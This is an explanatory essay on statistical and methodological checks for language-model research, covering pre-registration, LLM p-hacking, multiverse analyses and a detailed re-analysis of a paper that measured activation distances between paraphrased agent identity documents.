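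There is weaker evidence that a dated plan helps without review. Vaccaro cites early evidence that pre-registered studies find smaller effects and more null results. However, in 2024 Olmo van den Akker and colleagues compared 193 pre-registered psychology studies with 193 similar studies that were not pre-registered. The pre-registered studies had larger samples, but they did not have fewer positive results or smaller effects. Reviewing the plan and guaranteeing publication may therefore matter more than dating the plan.

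In a prominent 2023 paper, John Protzko and colleagues reported that new findings from four laboratories replicated very well, and credited practices such as pre-registration and large samples. *Nature Human Behaviour* retracted the paper in September 2024, so it no longer counts as evidence that these practices improve replication. According to the retraction notice, the authors had not pre-registered the analyses behind the main claim, although the paper said they had, and they had chosen some analyses with knowledge of the data. The case shows why readers should compare a paper with its plan instead of relying on the word "pre-registered".

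There seems to be no similar comparison for machine learning, only individual papers. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026), a study of what goes wrong when people merge models, lists 14 predictions with the authors' confidence in each. Seven held, four failed and three had mixed results. *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026) reports the opposite of what the study was designed to show. These papers show that some authors publish failed predictions, but people who register their plans may be unusually willing to do so even without registration.

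### Running the experiment in secret

In a study of people, the data do not exist until someone takes part, but researchers can run a released model at any time. A dishonest researcher can run the prompts, write a plan that fits the results, register it and run the same prompts again. Honest researchers can also fit a plan to earlier results without meaning to, by half-remembering what worked in the pilot.

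Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, suggest registering the plan and then running it on the next suitable model released. The plan has to define "suitable" precisely enough for an outsider to decide whether a new model qualifies. They tested the idea on two tasks with no true effect, using 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models. Models judged whether peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI in the first task, and which of two days of eating had fewer calories in the second. When a combination produced a false effect in one model, the effect disappeared in the next model in 73.9% of cases for the first task and 72.7% for the second.

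The second figure is less impressive than it looks because many chance results would disappear too. Each model compared 100 pairs of days, and a false effect meant choosing the later day at least 53% of the time when the true rate was about half. Random answers would reach 53% in about 31% of runs, so about 69% of random successes would disappear in the next model. The protocol is useful against such results, but the figure is weak evidence about whether deliberately tuned prompts carry over. In a pre-registered test, six of seven false effects disappeared, but all seven verdicts came from a single new model, Grok 4.20.

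Activation studies can use this method only with models whose weights are available. The next model may have a different number of layers, so the plan has to give a relative depth (such as 44% of the way through, instead of layer 14) and a recipe for recomputing the direction. If the effect doesn't appear in the new model, either the original result was false or the two models differ, so new prompts are a better test than a new model for a claim about one particular model.

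Another solution is for the researcher to register the plan and a definition of the property, then have a colleague who has not seen the pilot results write the test prompts. That way, the researcher can't have tried the prompts before registering the plan. But the colleague may understand the property differently or write prompts that differ in other ways. Sadasivan's fresh prompts, for example, were much harder for the model than the original ones. The plan should therefore include checks of length and difficulty, to be done before anyone computes the scores of interest.

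### Vague plans and frozen mistakes

Almost any result could satisfy a registered prediction like "Activations will differ between the conditions in the middle layers". It doesn't specify the layer, the token position, the measure, the direction of the difference or how large the difference must be to count. The author can test a plan by giving it to another person or a coding agent, along with some made-up scores. If they can't get the same g and verdict as the author, the plan is too vague. Registering the analysis code as well removes most of the remaining freedom.

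Registered code can still contain mistakes. In one of Merin's studies, the frozen code required 90% accuracy instead of the planned 50%, and Merin corrected it after the first run. Xu and Chen began their project after discovering that their software had been sending the model the correct answers. An earlier replication had not revealed this because it used the same software.

Reviewers of a registered report can catch some of these problems while they can still be fixed. Workshops at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, tried a similar format in 2020 and 2021. The main drawback is delay, since a review can take months and new models come out in the meantime. For a small study, asking one critical colleague to review the plan is a quicker substitute.

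### Reporting every reasonable specification

Researchers who don't want to commit to one analysis can run all the reasonable ones and report every result, which is called a multiverse or specification-curve analysis. Vaccaro used this method to study anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to drift towards a number mentioned earlier. Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of the experiment, varying the model, system prompt, question, distance of the anchor, way of presenting it and treatment of outliers. The results ranged from strong anchoring to a strong effect in the opposite direction. An author could have picked three models that agreed and presented them as a robustness check.

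In an activation study, the researcher could compute g for each of the 288 combinations of layer, token reading and measure counted earlier, always subtracting in the same order. The researcher would then plot the values from smallest to largest and mark the choices behind each one underneath. A joint test then works like permutation of the maximum, but uses the median of the 288 values instead of the largest.

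This method depends on someone deciding which specifications are reasonable, so the list belongs in the plan. All 288 specifications use the same prompts, so a difference in prompt length between the conditions can affect all the results. The median g can also miss a real effect that appears in only a few layers. If the researcher expects such an effect, the largest g is a better statistic for the joint test.

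## How would a careful reader appraise one published result?

*Identity as Attractor* (Vasilenko, 2026) reports a Cohen's d of about 1.9 and a p-value below 10⁻²⁷ from fifteen documents. The difference is real, and the usual formula gives an even larger d, about 4.4. But paraphrases of almost any document would produce most of that difference, so it is weak evidence of anything special about identity. Readers can work this out because Vasilenko reported means, standard deviations and test statistics, and published the documents, code and results.

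### The experiment

Vasilenko built an AI agent called YAR. A document in the system prompt describes the agent's character, memory and priorities. The project page, YAR (2026), describes this document as coordinates in activation space instead of instructions. If that is right, differently worded versions of the document should produce nearly the same activations in the model.

Vasilenko rewrote the document by hand seven times, keeping the content but changing the wording, sentence structure and organisation, which gave eight YAR documents including the original. He compared these with seven documents of similar length and structure describing other agents. He ran all fifteen through Llama 3.1 8B, averaged the activations over tokens at layers 8, 16 and 24, and measured the cosine distance between documents (1 minus the cosine of the angle between their average activations). He repeated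 the experiment on Gemma 2 9B.

The eight YAR documents form 28 pairs with one another and 56 pairs with the seven other documents. The Llama results are:

| Layer | Mean distance between YAR documents (SD) | Mean distance from YAR to other agents (SD) | Printed d | d with the pooled SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0106 (0.0032) | 0.0260 (0.0036) | 1.91 | 4.43 |
| 16 | 0.0121 (0.0034) | 0.0329 (0.0057) | 1.89 | 4.11 |
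| 24 | 0.0070 (0.0022) | 0.0221 (0.0039) | 1.91 | 4.40 |

At layer 8, these distances correspond to angles of about 8° and 13°.

### Recalculating d

For layer 8, the pooled standard deviation is √[(27 × 0.0032² + 55 × 0.0036²)/82], or 0.0035. The means differ by 0.0154, so d is 4.4.

The printed 1.91 comes from dividing the gap by the standard deviation of all 84 distances together, about 0.0080. The gap itself increases that standard deviation, so this version of d cannot exceed about 2.12 with 28 distances in one group and 56 in the other. The three printed values are therefore similar mainly because they are all close to that limit.

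Two other printed results support the larger figure. The Mann–Whitney U counts how often a distance between two YAR documents exceeds a distance from YAR to another agent. Out of 28 × 56 = 1,568 comparisons, it is 0 at layers 8 and 24 and 2 at layer 16. For normally distributed values, a d of 1.91 would give a U of about 140, and a d of 4.4 a U of about 1. The p-value at layer 8, 4.6 × 10⁻²⁸, requires a t of about 20, which matches the printed means and standard deviations. A d of 1.91 would give a t of about 8 and a p-value near 10⁻¹². The unusual standardiser made the effect look smaller, so it did not help the author's case.

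Elsewhere in the paper, Vasilenko averaged over only the first 256 tokens of each document, got a d above 2.3, and concluded that the identity signal is concentrated in the early sections. If this d comes from the same 84 pairs, it is above the ceiling of 2.12, so he must have calculated it differently from the 1.9. Comparing the two values then shows nothing about where the signal is.

The small-sample correction in Hedges' g hardly matters here. It lowers the estimate from 4.43 to 4.39 if the sample size is taken as the 84 distances, and to about 4.2 if it is taken as the 15 documents. Neither version is strictly correct, because Hedges derived the correction for independent scores, which these distances are not.

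### Fifteen documents and 84 distances

Each YAR document contributes to 14 of the 84 distances, so one oddly worded paraphrase would change a sixth of the data. Brain researchers have the same problem when they compare responses to pairs of stimuli, as in *Categorical representation from sound and sight in the ventral occipito-temporal cortex*, a study of sighted and blind people. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, which describes software for these comparisons, recommends shuffling the stimulus labels as a valid test for a fixed group of subjects. The equivalent in Vasilenko's study is to shuffle the labels of whole documents.

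Fifteen documents can be divided into groups of eight and seven in 6,435 ways. If the real division gives the largest gap, as seems likely, p is 1/6,435, or about 0.00016, which is the smallest p-value possible with these documents, however large the gap.

Vasilenko also reports permutation tests, with p < 10⁻⁴ for every layer and model, which is below the limit. Another of his tests compares the eight YAR documents with three control documents that have the same headings and layout. Eleven documents can be divided into eight and three in only 165 ways, so p cannot be below 0.006, yet he again reports p < 10⁻⁴. Random shuffling does not avoid this limit, because about one shuffle in 165 would recreate the real division. Both tests must therefore have shuffled the individual distances, as if they were independent.

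Other fields use the same shortcut. *Representation of abstract semantic knowledge in populations of human single neurons* tested whether brain cells respond more similarly to items from the same category by shuffling the "within" and "between" labels on pairs of items 100,000 times.

A careful reader also checks very small permutation p-values for a simpler mistake. Some software returns p = 0 when no random shuffle produces a gap as large as the real one, but *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2016) shows that this value is impossible. The formula given earlier for randomised networks, which adds 1 to both counts, also works for shuffles, and *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) gives the proof and the conditions. With 10,000 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/10,001.

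A p-value of 0.00016 is still strong evidence against chance, and would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for about 320 comparisons. But the null hypothesis is that all fifteen documents are interchangeable, and there was no reason to believe that, because eight of them are versions of one text.

### What Vasilenko fixed beforehand

Vasilenko chose the three layers before collecting data and recorded the choice in a commit. They lie a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through Llama's 32 layers, and he reports results for all three. This removes the suspicion that he picked the layer with the best result, and the similar results across the layers also make such selection implausible.

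The paper relies on the commit, which is a weaker record than the Open Science Framework pre-registration he promised on the project page. The main Llama run took 87 seconds, so no date could prove that he hadn't run it earlier. This matters little here because the predicted result would have been unsurprising.

The paper also reports a d above 1.82 at every layer of Gemma, again apparently calculated with the total standard deviation. This shows that the pattern is not peculiar to Llama, but because Gemma read the same fifteen documents, it does not show that the pattern holds for other identities.

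### Paraphrases of a financial analyst

The comparison between YAR and the other agents changes two things at once. The YAR documents share an identity, and because they are paraphrases of one another, they also share content. Separating the effects of identity and content requires paraphrases of the other agents' documents.

Vasilenko ran this control for one of the seven. He wrote seven paraphrases of a document describing Sigma, a financial analyst, and measured the distances between the Sigma versions:

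| Model and layer | Between YAR versions | Between Sigma versions | YAR to other agents | Share of the gap specific to YAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 | 0.0106 | 0.0120 | 0.0260 | 9% |
| Llama, 16 | 0.0121 | 0.0144 | 0.0329 | 11% |
| Llama, 24 | 0.0070 | 0.0084 | 0.0221 | 9% |
| Gemma, 8 | 0.0035 | 0.0042 | 0.0107 | 10% |
| Gemma, 16 | 0.0032 | 0.0040 | 0.0082 | 16% |
| Gemma, 24 | 0.0027 | 0.0041 | 0.0075 | 29% |

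The last column is the difference between the YAR and Sigma distances divided by the gap in the main experiment. On Llama, an ordinary financial analyst reproduces about nine tenths of the effect. Vasilenko acknowledges in the paper that paraphrases of any coherent document form a cluster. His abstract and summary page leave Sigma out, so someone who reads only those would miss the most informative result in the study.

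He argues that the remaining difference matters because YAR's versions are closer together than Sigma's in all six rows, with d between 0.46 and 0.88. But the YAR document has 609 words and Sigma's has 146. An average over more tokens depends less on any single choice of words, so length alone could make the YAR versions look more alike. The p-values, from 0.001 to 0.091, appear to treat the 28 distances per agent as independent. A claim about elaborate and simple identities in general would also rest on only one example of each.

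*Measuring What Persists* (Tanner, 2026), a study of another agent, shows how much such a control can change the interpretation of a result. Tanner gave a model three questions and measured how far apart its distributions of answers were. The three distances were equal and as large as the measure allows. They were exactly the same without the identity document, so the pattern came from the questions, though without this control it might have looked like a signature of the agent's identity. In a later experiment, the distances shrank when Tanner filled the conversation with repetitive text, and the 95% interval excluded the original value. The shrinkage disappeared with varied text of up to 150,000 tokens.

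### Format and vocabulary

The paper controls well for format. In the strictest control, the three control documents have the same section structure, headings and data labels as YAR's and differ only in the agent they describe. Most of the gap remains on both models, so shared formatting cannot be the main explanation.

Format matters somewhat more than the paper suggests, though. At Llama's layer 8, matching the format reduces the other agents' distance from 0.0260 to 0.0223. Vasilenko says structure contributes about 15% of the primary effect, but that is roughly its share of the whole distance. As a share of the gap of 0.0154, it is 24%, and at the other two Llama layers it is 34% and 26%. Three control documents are too few to measure these shares precisely or to support the claim that Gemma's deeper layers are completely insensitive to structure, which rests on two non-significant differences.

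Documents in the same format can still differ in vocabulary. Eight descriptions of the same agent are likely to repeat its name and many technical terms, and averaging over tokens preserves much of that overlap. An untrained network could therefore also place the YAR versions close together. None of the eight sets of experiments listed in the repository uses random weights. Running the fifteen documents through twenty randomised copies of Llama would show how much of the gap depends on training.

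To his credit, Vasilenko also reports a result that counts against his interpretation. When he used only the activation at each document's last token, d was about zero, whether he kept the full text or cut it to 512 or 256 tokens. He concludes that identity is spread over the whole sequence, but the result fits the vocabulary explanation at least as well, because averaging over tokens preserves word overlap and the last token may not. The last token is also the only one that can draw on the entire document, so if the document put the model into a particular state, that activation should show some trace of it. The null result is not decisive, since the final words and punctuation strongly affect the last token's activation.

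### Reading about YAR

Another experiment tested whether reading a scientific description of YAR moves the model towards the region of the YAR documents. At Llama's layer 24, the distance from the centre of that region was 0.762 for a neutral prompt, 0.268 for an earlier version of the paper and 0.006 for the identity document. Vasilenko calculates that the paper moves the model 65% of the way there.

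An unrelated paper about protein folding had a distance of 0.347, which is 55% of the way. The text about YAR and the text about proteins are therefore only about 10 percentage points apart, or 17 on Gemma. With one text of each kind, we can't tell whether another pair would give the same order.

The two papers also differ in length. The description of YAR has 1,361 tokens, close to the identity document's 1,631, while the protein paper fills 4,096. Vasilenko nevertheless calls them length-matched in his conclusion. Elsewhere he argues that the extra length makes the test conservative, but it could equally favour his hypothesis. In models like Llama, the first token's activation is often far larger than those of other tokens. If the average includes it, texts of similar length will have more similar averages whatever they are about.

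Vasilenko distinguishes between knowing about an identity and operating as that identity. These distances can't support this distinction, because in both cases the model has only read a text. In a small exploratory test of behaviour, he added the difference between the average YAR activation and the average control activation to Llama's activations while it answered five questions. He marked each answer on five yes-or-no criteria. The score rose from 1.4 to 1.8 out of 5, compared with 2.0 when the model had the full document.

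That is an increase in the total score from 7 to 9 marks out of 25. Both extra marks came from the memory continuity criterion, and the score rose at only one of four strengths. At the two highest, it fell below the baseline. Vasilenko calls the result directional and not conclusive, and says the Gemma version is uninterpretable because the model's prompt format has no system role.

The word "attractor" also implies more than the measurements show. In dynamical systems, an attractor is a set of states that a system moves towards from different starting points. Vasilenko says his claim is about geometry, not movement. There is little sign of movement specific to YAR across the layers, at least in Llama. Between layers 8 and 24, the YAR versions move 34% closer together and the Sigma versions 30%.

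### The claim that survives

The data support the narrower claim that, in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, eight versions of one agent's identity document have more similar average activations than documents about different agents do. This held at three layers chosen in advance, and shared formatting explains only a minority of the difference. The result is useful to someone who wants to reword a system prompt, but it does not guarantee that the agent will behave the same way.

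The data do not show that identity documents differ from other texts, that YAR's document is special among them, or that the model takes on an identity. There seems to be no independent replication or published reply that would change this assessment.

A follow-up could test whether identity documents are special by making the document family the unit of analysis. A family is one document and its paraphrases:

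| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Families | 20 that define an agent and 20 that describe something else, such as a company or a machine |
| Documents | An original and three paraphrases per family, all with the same layout and about 1,600 tokens |
| Writers | The same people or the same language model for both kinds of family |
| Score | Average distance between the four versions, one number per family |
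| Primary test | Hedges' g between the two kinds of family at layer 24 of Llama |
| Baselines | The same analysis on word counts and on 20 randomised networks |
| Secondary reading | The last token before the model replies to a fixed question |
| Behaviour | Blind raters judge whether answers given under two paraphrases come from the same agent |

Each score uses only the family's own documents, so the families don't share distances and the ordinary formulas for g apply. If identity documents are special, their versions should be closer together than those of the other texts. With twenty families of each kind, the test would have 87% power to detect a true effect of 1 but only 34% power to detect an effect of 0.5, so a null result wouldn't rule out a moderate difference. YAR could be one of the twenty agents, and its rank among them would show whether it is unusual.

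Writing 160 documents would take far longer than running them, which would take about a quarter of an hour per model at the pace of the original run. An easier first step requires no new documents. Anyone can download Vasilenko's files, shuffle the labels of the fifteen documents, and recalculate the gap with each document left out in turn.

### The checks in order

1. State the claim, and note what varied in the study: prompts, documents, identities or models.
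2. Recalculate d or g from the means and standard deviations, and compare it with the printed t, U or p.
3. Count the independent units, and work out the smallest p-value they allow.
4. Look for a dated plan, and estimate how many analyses the result would survive.
5. List every other difference between the conditions, and find the control for each.
6. Ask what ordinary material or an untrained network would have produced.
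7. Check whether a replication used new material or only a new model.
8. Read the null results and the exploratory ones, and compare them with the abstract.
9. Write down the narrowest claim that the data support, and the experiment that would test the rest.
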